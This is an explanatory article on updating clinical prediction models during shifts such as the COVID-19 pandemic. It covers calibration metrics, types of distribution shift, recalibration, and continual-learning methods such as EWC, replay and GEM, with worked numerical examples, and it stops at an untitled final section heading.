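# Updating clinical prediction models with new patient data without full retraining

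## Clinical prediction models, outbreaks and the ways to update a model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as death, a heart attack or respiratory failure. Doctors use these models to decide whom to treat and whom to watch. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke to guide preventive treatment, while EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death after heart surgery. Most models go unchanged for years after release. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that the second version of EuroSCORE came some 13 years after the first, although surgical results had improved so fast that the original soon went out of date.

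During an outbreak, that ageing happens within weeks or months. In the COVID-19 pandemic, infections moved from older to younger people, doctors changed their treatments, vaccines arrived and new variants of the virus behaved differently. Thakur, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Aware SGD*, list these changes and warn that a model trained early in the pandemic may work less well by the third or fourth wave. A hospital can respond by updating the model on each new batch of records instead of building a new one from all the records. Such an update can be very small or change every part of the model, and it can also make the model worse.

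### What the model takes in and puts out

Take a hospital that wants to know which of its inpatients will need more help with breathing within the next 24 hours. For each patient the model takes in features such as age, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, laboratory results and the concentration of oxygen the patient already receives. It puts out one number. An output of 0.12 means that of 100 patients like this one, about 12 should get worse by this time tomorrow. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the program multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $\beta$, adds up the products and a constant (the intercept), and converts the sum into a probability $p$:

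$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the outcome. A neural network puts several layers of such sums between the features and the output, so it has many more weights. Training either model means choosing weights that fit past patients whose outcome (the "label") is on record.

A useful model has to rank patients well (discrimination) and give accurate probabilities (calibration). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* sorts 32 performance measures into five domains and treats discrimination and calibration separately.

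 That guidance, published in 2024, deals with yes-or-no outcomes like the one here.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of the outcome.

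A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, and 5% of one group of 800 deteriorate, as do 30% of the other 200. Model A gives these groups risks of 5% and 30%, while model B gives them 10% and 60%. Both models rank the patients in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.72. But model B predicts 200 deteriorations when only 100 occur. If the hospital moves every patient with a predicted risk above 50% to a high-dependency unit, it will move 200 patients using model B and none using model A.

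*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, validated on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

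The integrated calibration index (ICI) puts calibration into one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, define it by first drawing a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. If $x$ is a predicted risk, $x_c$ the height of the curve at that point and $\phi(x)$ the density of patients there, then

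$$\text{ICI} = \int_0^1 |x - x_c|\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

Model A above has an ICI of 0. Model B is wrong by 0.05 for 80% of patients and by 0.30 for the other 20%, so its ICI is 0.10. Because the ICI weights errors by the number of patients, large errors that affect few patients raise it only a little. Austin and Steyerberg compared four models of death after a heart attack, and a random forest (a program that averages many decision trees) had the smallest maximum error, 0.066, against 0.238 for plain logistic regression. But the random forest's ICI was worse, 0.027 against 0.014, because the regression's large errors occurred where there were few patients.

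The ICI takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. For the curve it is based on, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. If one inpatient in ten gets worse, a hospital would need about 2,000 patients to reach that minimum, which it may not have early in an outbreak.

### Three ways the data can change

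A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is now applied to. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, distinguish three kinds by which part of the joint distribution of features $X$ and outcome $Y$ has changed.

In a covariate shift, or case-mix shift, the distribution of patient features, $P(X)$, changes, as it did when COVID-19 moved from older to younger patients. If the relationship between features and outcome stays the same, a well-specified model can remain accurate, because a 40-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before. In practice, however, the model was trained on few 40-year-olds, so its estimates for them may be poor.

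In a prior probability shift, the outcome rate $P(Y)$ changes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how hospital admissions shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients during the pandemic, partly because people with mild illness stayed away. The paper classifies this as a change in the relationship between inputs and target, but for a model of individual risk it is mainly a change in which patients arrive and how many of them get worse.

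A concept shift changes $P(Y|X)$, the relationship between the features and the outcome. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, in *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19*, found that patients who deteriorated in hospital had low oxygen saturation and needed a lot of oxygen, while their other vital signs were only slightly abnormal. A model that relied on a fast pulse or falling blood pressure would therefore underestimate the risk for some of these patients. Adjusting the overall risk level would not fix this, because the weights on individual features are wrong.

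These shifts usually occur together, and some are unrelated to disease. In the intensive-care records that Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined, the switch to a newer international system of diagnosis codes was a major source of shift, and model performance fell with it.

### Outcomes arrive late

A hospital can only update a model on patients whose outcomes it knows. If the model predicts deterioration within 24 hours, the hospital waits a day for each outcome. Other models predict outcomes further ahead. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* concerns the survival of COVID-19 patients at 28 days. On 1 May, the most recent patients with a full 28-day follow-up are those from 3 April, and a wave of infections can change in those four weeks.

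If an analyst counts patients who have already died but leaves out those whose outcomes aren't yet known, the recent death rate looks too high. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest monitoring an earlier outcome instead. For example, a team with a 30-day survival model can track how well it predicts 5-day survival. This works as a warning that the model may be getting worse, but it is a weaker basis for an update, because a new treatment might postpone deaths past the fifth day without preventing them.

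### From leaving the model alone to starting again

The options below are listed roughly from the smallest change to the largest, although a protected update may change the weights less than plain fine-tuning does.

| Option | What changes | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | Nothing | None, though checking it takes new outcomes |
| Recalibration | One or two numbers applied to the output | A recent batch |
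| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | A recent batch |
| Incremental learning with protection | Potentially every weight, under a constraint | A recent batch and, for some methods, stored or generated old examples |
| Full retraining | Everything, from scratch | All records so far |

A static model has the advantage of always giving the same risk for the same readings. Jenkins and colleagues point out that comparisons between hospitals need a fixed standard of this kind.

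Recalibration multiplies the old model's log-odds by a slope $b$ and adds a constant $a$. Often adding $a$ is enough. Suppose the share of patients who get worse rises from 10% to 20%, while the mix of patient characteristics within each outcome group stays the same. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 2.25 corrects the model. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 20%, and one of 50% becomes 69%. The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot raise the AUROC.

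Incremental learning (also called continual learning) updates a model with new batches of data without retraining it on all the data. One form, fine-tuning, continues training an existing model on the new data alone, with no protection against forgetting what it learned from the old data. Other forms reduce forgetting through replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, or regularization, which penalizes changes to the model's weights or outputs.

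Full retraining uses all records collected so far, but some authors use "retraining" to mean fitting a new model to recent patients only. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that this second practice discards the information in the existing model, can overfit (fit the noise in a small sample) and may do no better than recalibration.

How much a model needs to change depends on what is wrong with it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, advises that simple recalibration often does about as well as more complex revision when a model ranks patients well and only its probabilities are off. A model that ranks patients poorly may need new weights. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting never beat recalibration in its tests and often needed substantially more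 data. A hospital can also combine recalibration and retraining over time. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Its developers monitored it for six years, and retraining it once and recalibrating it twice gave better calibration than either leaving it unchanged or retraining it every year.

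### The same question, asked about different patients

Research on incremental learning distinguishes three scenarios, which *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) set out to make experiments comparable. In task-incremental learning, a model learns distinct tasks one after another and is always given the identity of the current task. For example, a network might learn to predict kidney failure and later also respiratory failure, with a separate output for each. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, as when a program that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "bacterial pneumonia" must add "COVID-19". In domain-incremental learning, the question and the possible answers stay the same but the data distribution changes. A domain is a population or period with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one pandemic wave.

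Most clinical updating is domain-incremental, meaning that the model still predicts the same outcome, such as whether a patient's breathing will get worse by the next day, but the patients, treatments and disease change. *Continual Learning of Longitudinal Health Records* (Armstrong and Clifton, 2021) gives the example of a decision model that a hospital updates every year on that year's data.

The standard definition assumes that the model is not given each patient's domain, which fits hospitals imperfectly. A hospital has the date, the ward and often a virus test result, so it could in principle keep one model per domain and choose between them. This gets harder when domains overlap, for instance when vaccinated and unvaccinated patients with different variants share a ward.

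### Measuring what an update erased

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier domains after training on a new one. Researchers first demonstrated it in small neural networks in 1989 and 1990. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress that limited network capacity is not the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together.

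To measure it, one sets aside test patients from the old domain and scores the model on them before and after the update. Say the breathing model has an AUROC of 0.85 on pre-pandemic patients, and after updates on the first wave and then the second it scores 0.74 on those same patients. It has lost 0.11. With several domains, backward transfer averages such differences. If $A_{i,j}$ is the score on domain $j$ after training on domain $i$, and there are $T$ domains in all, then

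$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,j} - A_{j,j}\right)$$

If the score on first-wave patients also fell, from 0.82 to 0.80, backward transfer is the mean of −0.11 and −0.02, or −0.065. A positive value would mean that later training improved the model's scores on earlier patients, which van de Ven and colleagues describe as hard to achieve. *Continuous Diagnosis and Prognosis by Controlling the Update Process* (2022) uses this measure to compare training methods on data that include sepsis and COVID-19 records.

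Average performance alone can hide forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two models with identical averages, one that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one, and another that does the reverse. A fair test of forgetting also has to include calibration. If a hospital recalibrates its model to a severe wave, the AUROC on pre-pandemic patients is unchanged, so backward transfer in AUROC is zero, but the model may now overestimate the risk of every one of those patients.

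### Why not simply retrain on everything?

Full retraining avoids much of this trouble because the model trains on old and new patients together. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to do this despite the large computing costs. In medicine, the arguments against it are that computing is expensive and that old records may be inaccessible or no longer apply.

Computing cost is a weak reason to avoid fully retraining the models most hospitals would update. It matters for neural networks that take weeks to train, but these hospital models typically use a table with a few dozen features per patient. Austin and Steyerberg fitted each of four models 2,000 times on samples of about 9,300 patients to obtain confidence intervals for their heart-attack comparison. A hospital that wants one new model a week can easily afford the computing. Cleaning the data and checking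 the result take far more labour, but a careful team has to do much of that for any update.

A better reason to avoid full retraining is that the old records may be unavailable. Armstrong and Clifton cite privacy and storage limits that prevent a team from accumulating records for retraining. The problem is smallest for a hospital that still holds the records it used to build its model, and much larger when a model moves between institutions, since a hospital that buys one from a vendor may receive the weights without the training records. An incremental method can then build on what the model learned from those records. Jenkins and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which estimates from past data serve as the starting assumption for the next update, and they list not having to store the data as an advantage of continual updating.

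The claim that old records no longer apply needs some qualification. Jenkins and colleagues give a simple example in its favour. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years and a developer pools all five years of data, the model ends up calibrated to the middle of the period rather than the present. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compared three models using data from 166,394 Swedish heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital. One model was trained on all records equally, one on recent records only, and one on all records, with each old record weighted by how closely the patient resembled recent patients.

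They judged the models partly by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. When the case mix had changed only partly and recent patients were scarce, the weighted model did best, with a slope of 0.98. With enough recent patients, the model trained only on recent records did slightly better than the weighted model, with a slope of 0.95 against 0.92. After a complete change of case mix, the two models had the same slope, 0.77 with few recent patients and 0.94 with enough. Old records therefore helped when the old and current case mix overlapped and recent patients were few, which is roughly the position of a hospital some weeks into an outbreak. However, the method assumes that the relationship between features and outcome has stayed the same, and a new disease can change that relationship.

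Discarding older training data does not reliably protect a model against drift. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that models predicting death after surgery lost performance during the pandemic, and that training them on only the most recent data did not make them more robust.

For small models on tabular data, the main reasons to avoid full retraining are that the old records may be unavailable or no longer relevant, and these reasons can call for different updating methods. If patients like the old ones won't return, forgetting them does little harm, and plain fine-tuning may be enough. Thakur and colleagues take this view for models that only have to work on the new population. Protection against forgetting is worthwhile when the old records are unavailable but similar patients are still arriving, or will again after the wave has passed.

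## Theory: why new training overwrites old learning, and how the remedies work

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained simple neural networks on one set of data and then on another, and found that even a little training on the second set caused drastic forgetting of the first. They called the effect catastrophic because people forget far less in such circumstances. Earlier researchers had expected forgetting to be mild. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and others guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

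### Why the changes do not cancel out

A network learns by gradient descent. At each step the program computes the loss, a number for how badly the model fits the current batch of patients, and moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the new loss, one for each weight. The old patients appear nowhere in this formula, but their loss depends on the same weights. After one small step it changes by about

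$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on new patients also lowers the old loss, but if they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. These changes tend to add up over many steps because every step lowers the same new loss, so a weight that the old and new data push in opposite directions keeps moving the same way. The first steps do little harm because the old loss is nearly flat around its minimum, but it rises faster the further the weights move away.

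### One weight, two groups of patients

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, say the weight on breathing rate. It fits pre-pandemic patients best at $\theta = 1$ and pandemic patients best at $\theta = 3$, with these losses:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\cdot 4(\theta-1)^2 \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$$

The factor 4 is the curvature of the old loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. It could be four times the curvature of the new loss because the hospital has four times as many old patients as new ones.

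Fine-tuning starts at 1 and ends at 3. The new loss falls from 2 to 0, and the old loss rises from 0 to 8. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for leaving the old value, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. The program then minimizes

$$\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\cdot 4(\theta-1)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the slope is zero where $(\theta - 3) + 4(\theta - 1) = 0$, so $\theta = 1.4$.

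| | $\theta$ | Old loss | New loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | 1.05 | 0.005 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.4 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.43 | 4.08 | 0.16 | 4.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the same result as joint training on both groups, because the old loss here is exactly a parabola and the penalty is therefore equal to it. A hospital that had deleted every old record and kept only the numbers 1 and 4 would get the same model as one that had kept all its records.

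The table also shows the stability-plasticity trade-off, in which a model that retains what it learned (stability) becomes less able to learn something new (plasticity). No value of $\lambda$ brings both losses to zero. The best value depends on which patients arrive next, and is zero if none of them resemble the old ones.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that many settings of a network's weights perform equally well. In a network with thousands of weights, a setting that suits the new data therefore probably exists close to the old one, and the update only has to find it.

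### Deriving the penalty from Bayes' rule

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the penalty with Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (how plausible each setting of the weights is before one sees the data) into a posterior (how plausible it is afterwards). When data come in two batches, the posterior from the old batch can serve as the prior for the new one:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

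The first term on the right is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed. The second term contains everything the old records can contribute, so anyone who has it no longer needs the records. Nobody can compute this second term exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it.

At the old solution $\theta^*$ the old posterior has a peak, so its slope there is zero. Near the peak a parabola describes it well:

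$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvatures, including those between pairs of weights. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the next step in detail. If the model fits the old data well, $H$ is close to the number of old patients multiplied by the Fisher information $F$. For weight $i$ the diagonal entry of $F$ is

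$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta^*)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

This is the squared effect of a small change in the weight on the log-probability of an outcome. The average runs over the old patients and, for each patient, over both possible outcomes in the proportions that the model predicts. A model with 10,000 weights would have 100 million entries in the full matrix, so EWC keeps only the 10,000 on the diagonal. The loss for the update becomes

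$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare each term of the sum to a spring that ties a weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. EWC reduced the forgetting and still let the network learn new tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a paper with the same title. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, but the network learned the new tasks slightly less well.

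The derivation assumes that one setting of the weights produced both batches, which is reasonable when only the mix of patients has changed. After a concept shift, the same readings carry a different risk, so no single setting could have produced both batches, and even exact Bayesian updating would end at a compromise like 1.4. A hospital that suspects such a shift has good reason to choose a small $\lambda$.

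For a third batch, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each earlier task. Huszár shows that this counts the first task twice, because training had already pulled the second solution towards the first. Suppose a second pandemic wave also fits best at $\theta = 3$, with curvature 1. Joint training on all three groups gives $\theta = 1.67$, but separate penalties around 1 and 1.4 give 1.4, so the second wave does not change the model. Huszár instead proposes a single penalty around the latest solution, with the importance values added up. This gives 1.67 in the example, and storage no longer grows with the number of batches.

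### When the importance values are rough

The worked example needs a curvature of exactly 4. If the hospital had estimated it as 1, the update would end at $\theta = 2$, with an old loss of 2 and a new loss of 0.5. The total loss of 2.5 is higher than the total of 2 without an update.

Even a correct curvature describes the loss only near the old solution, because real losses are not parabolas. For example, if a patient in the old data deteriorated and the model had predicted a 99% risk, that patient's loss is 0.01. If new training lowers the prediction to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. A penalty based on the curvature at the old solution estimates the increase as only 0.42.

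Many implementations make this worse by using the "empirical" Fisher information, which counts only the outcome each patient actually had. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that this version gives almost no weight to old examples the model already fits well, although later training can still make the model forget them. For the patient above, the importance on the log-odds scale drops from 0.0099 to 0.0001. Wiest's corrected penalty divides out this effect and raised accuracy on a difficult image benchmark by 2 percentage points over ordinary EWC.

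The flaw probably matters less for a well-calibrated clinical model. Among 100 old patients with a predicted risk of 99%, one should stay well, and that patient contributes 0.98 to the total. The average is then 0.0099, the same as for the exact Fisher information. The flaw is worst in networks that have nearly memorized their training examples, and clinical outcomes are too noisy for a model to do this without overfitting. But the importance values of a well-calibrated model depend heavily on a few patients with unexpected outcomes, which makes them unreliable in small datasets.

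Keeping only the diagonal causes a different error. Suppose pulse and breathing rate rise and fall together, so the old data determine only the sum of their weights. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\cdot4(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ and the old solution be (1, 1). Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 8. The diagonal penalty is 4 in both cases. Vital signs and laboratory results are often correlated like this.

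*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) tests how much these details matter in practice by comparing five ways of computing the importance values. On an easy digit benchmark, all five reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 85% without EWC. On harder images, the exact calculation reached 84.9% and the empirical version 83.3%, compared with 69.5% without EWC. An exact calculation on 500 old examples reached 84.6%, so using fewer examples saved time with less loss of accuracy than using a cruder formula.

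Popular software libraries use an even rougher version that squares the summed gradient of a whole batch. Its accuracy was similar to the empirical version's, but on the digits it needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. A hospital therefore can't reuse a published $\lambda$ unless it also uses the same code. For a yes-or-no outcome, the exact calculation takes only two gradients per patient, so a hospital has little reason to avoid it.

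### Measuring importance during training

EWC needs one more pass over the old records after training ends. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, gets its importance values during training instead. At each step the program multiplies the slope for a weight by the change in that weight. The running total $\omega_k$, with its sign reversed, measures how much of the fall in the loss came from weight $k$. At the end of the domain the program divides the total by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight has travelled, and adds up the results over all domains so far:

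$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{domains}}\frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi} \qquad L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\tilde\theta_k-\theta_k)^2$$

Here $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight at the end of the previous domain, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. If the weight in the worked example had started at 0, the old loss would have fallen from 2 to 0 over a distance of 1, which gives $\Omega = 2$. With $c = 1$ the penalty is $2(\theta-1)^2$, which again equals the old loss.

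The estimate is less exact with many weights and small random batches. Zenke and colleagues note that noise in the gradients usually makes the importance values too large, so $c$ generally has to be below 1. Between updates, the method stores one reference value and one importance value for each weight. During training, it also stores the running total.

For a hospital, the main difference between the two methods is when the importance values have to be computed. A developer who still has the records can compute EWC's values at any time, but synaptic intelligence has to compute its values during the original training, and nobody can reconstruct them from the finished weights.

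### Keeping the old predictions instead of the old weights

Learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, works even when a hospital has only the weights of the old model. Before the update, the program runs the old model on the new patients and records its predictions. It then trains the model to match both the real outcomes and those recorded predictions, a technique known as distillation:

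$$L = L_{\text{outcomes}}(y, p) + \lambda_o\,L_{\text{distil}}(p_{\text{old}}, p)$$

Li and Hoiem soften the probabilities in the second term so that small ones count for more. With their setting, a risk of 10% enters the formula as 25%. The weights can change freely as long as the predictions stay similar. The method stores a copy of the previous model, or just its recorded predictions, until the update is finished.

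Li and Hoiem designed the method for networks that gain a new output for each new task. The real labels train the new output, and the recorded predictions help preserve the old ones. Most clinical updates involve a single output, which is trained on both the labels and the recorded predictions. Suppose the old model gives a group of patients a risk of 10%, but 40% of them now deteriorate. Without softening, and with equal weight on both terms, the updated model will settle at 25%. This is useful if the group is so small that the 40% may be due to chance. But if the disease really has changed, the method preserves part of the old error, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

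The protection also covers only the kinds of patients in the new batch. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new examples may represent the old domain poorly, as does the textbook *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022). If a batch includes no patients over 80, the method does not prevent predictions for that age group from changing.

Researchers also disagree about whether the method can work without old data. Li and Hoiem found that it still performed well on the old task. They describe a nearly identical method, A-LTM, whose developers concluded that the original data were necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the experiments. They started from a large old dataset and added a small new one, whereas the A-LTM experiments did the opposite. Early in an outbreak, a hospital has many old records and few new ones, which favours the method, but after a year of large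 waves it may have more new records than old.

### Replaying old patients

Replay is the most direct remedy, and it doesn't depend on approximating the old loss with a parabola. However far the weights move, the old loss can be estimated from the stored patients' data. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) uses the simplest version, which stores and discards examples at random, and describes it as better than more complicated strategies.

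The usual loss gives every domain equal weight. After $s$ domains, the new patients get a weight of $1/s$ and the stored ones share the rest:

$$L = \frac1s L_{\text{new}} + \left(1-\frac1s\right)L_{\text{replay}}$$

King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, warn that this can overfit when the store is small, because the program keeps reusing the same few patients. Their alternative swaps the two weights and spaces out the stored patients so that each appears at most once in a pass through the new data. With 5,000 new patients and 500 stored ones, only every tenth step includes an old patient. The swap makes no difference at the second domain, where both weights are one half.

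When the outcome is rare, even a large store may contain few examples of it. In their experiments on deaths in intensive care, Armstrong and Clifton store up to 256 examples per domain. With a death rate of about 10%, a random sample of that size contains roughly 26 deaths, which is not many for preserving what a model has learned about who dies. Storing equal numbers of deaths and survivors provides more deaths, but a model trained on such a sample learns a death rate of 50%. Its predicted odds are then nine times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50% until someone recalibrates the model.

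GDumb (short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner") is an extreme form of replay. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania propose in *GDumb* to keep a fixed-size memory, balanced between the possible labels, and to train a new network from scratch on that memory alone whenever anyone needs predictions. They built it as a challenge to the field, and although it has no mechanism against forgetting, it beat nearly all the specialized methods they compared it with, often by large margins. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* objects that this isn't really continual learning, since the model never adapts. In a hospital, GDumb amounts to full retraining on a small sample, and it discards whatever the existing model had learned from records outside the memory.

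The published sampling rule stores a new example only if its label has not yet filled its share of the memory. With a memory of 1,000 and two labels, it stops accepting patients once it holds 500 with the outcome and 500 without. The rule was built for problems in which new labels keep arriving, and each new label frees up space. When a clinical model is updated with new patients but the same possible outcomes, the memory fills with the earliest patients and never includes later ones. Armstrong and Clifton describe a version that avoids this by keeping the most recent examples of each domain.

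### Projecting the update

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) also stores old examples, but trains on them only indirectly. It uses them to check each step in advance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the product of gradients that determines whether a step raises the old loss. For every earlier domain $k$ the program computes the gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples and compares it with the gradient $g$ on the new ones. If $g\cdot g_k \ge 0$ for all of them, it takes the step as planned. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that meets every condition:

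$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g\cdot g_k\ge 0 \ \text{ for all earlier } k$$

With one earlier domain and a conflict, the solution is

$$\tilde g = g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the new gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the old one is $(-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-1$, so the planned step would raise the old loss. The projection changes the new gradient to $(1.5, 1.5)$, whose dot product with the old gradient is zero. The resulting step still lowers the new loss and, to a first approximation, leaves the old one unchanged. With several earlier domains, the program must solve a small optimization problem (a quadratic program) with one unknown per domain. A variant called A-GEM needs less computation because it uses a single average gradient from a random sample of the stored examples.

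GEM is stricter than EWC because it does not allow even a small increase in loss on old patients in exchange for a large improvement on new ones. In the example with one weight, any change that reduces the new loss raises the old loss, so GEM stops almost immediately, near $\theta = 1$, and leaves the new loss near 2. This strictness makes GEM a poor fit for a concept shift.

GEM can work very well when tasks have something in common. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 sets of digits, each set rotated by a different angle, with 1,000 examples per set and a single pass through the data. GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 and EWC 0.55, and later training improved GEM's scores on earlier sets by 0.05. On a set of object photographs, GEM's accuracy rose from 0.49 with 200 stored examples to 0.65 with 5,120. GEM took 135 seconds on the rotated digits, compared with 11 for plain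 training, because it recomputes the gradient for every earlier task at each step.

### Replaying generated patients

If a hospital can't keep old records, it can train a second model to imitate them. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, pair a generator, which produces artificial inputs, with a solver, which makes the predictions. For each update the old generator $G$ produces artificial old patients $x'$, and the old solver $S_{\text{old}}$ supplies their labels. With a share $r$ of real new data, the new solver $S$ minimizes

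$$L = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{new}}}\big[\ell(S(x),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\ell(S(x'),S_{\text{old}}(x'))\big]$$

The program then trains a new generator on the same mixture of real and artificial inputs, so that it can produce artificial inputs from both domains next time. The second term resembles the method learning without forgetting, but it uses artificial versions of old patients, so it also covers groups that are missing from the new batch.

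Shin and colleagues state that the method is equivalent to joint training if the generator is perfect. An imperfect generator can be good enough for simple images. In a chain of five solvers, where each solver after the first learned only from a generator and the previous solver, accuracy on digits fell from 98.8% to 98.6%. Replaying random noise labeled by the old solver did not reduce forgetting.

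Hospital records are harder to imitate than digits. Armstrong and Clifton warn that sparse and complex sequences of measurements can prevent a generator from learning an adequate distribution. A generator may reproduce typical patients but miss rare combinations, such as a young patient with normal blood pressure and very low oxygen saturation. Later generators learn partly from the output of earlier ones, and they can't learn from that output what the earlier ones missed. The old solver also passes on its errors through its labels.

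### Separate weights for each domain

New training can't overwrite old learning if it leaves the old weights unchanged. The simplest design is one complete model per domain. Progressive networks reduce this duplication by freezing the old network and adding new units that can use its features. Zenke and colleagues observe that this prevents forgetting entirely but makes the network grow with every task. It also requires someone to identify each patient's domain.

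Isolation also leaves each new set of weights with few patients to learn from. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits, training a separate small network for each angle prevented forgetting, but average accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for GEM. Li and Hoiem also report that expanding a network can do worse than fine-tuning when there is too little data to train the added weights. A hospital has this problem early in an outbreak. It can avoid it with a limited form of isolation, keeping one shared model and recalibrating it separately for each site or period, which adds only one or two parameters per domain.

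### Freezing the network and changing its examples

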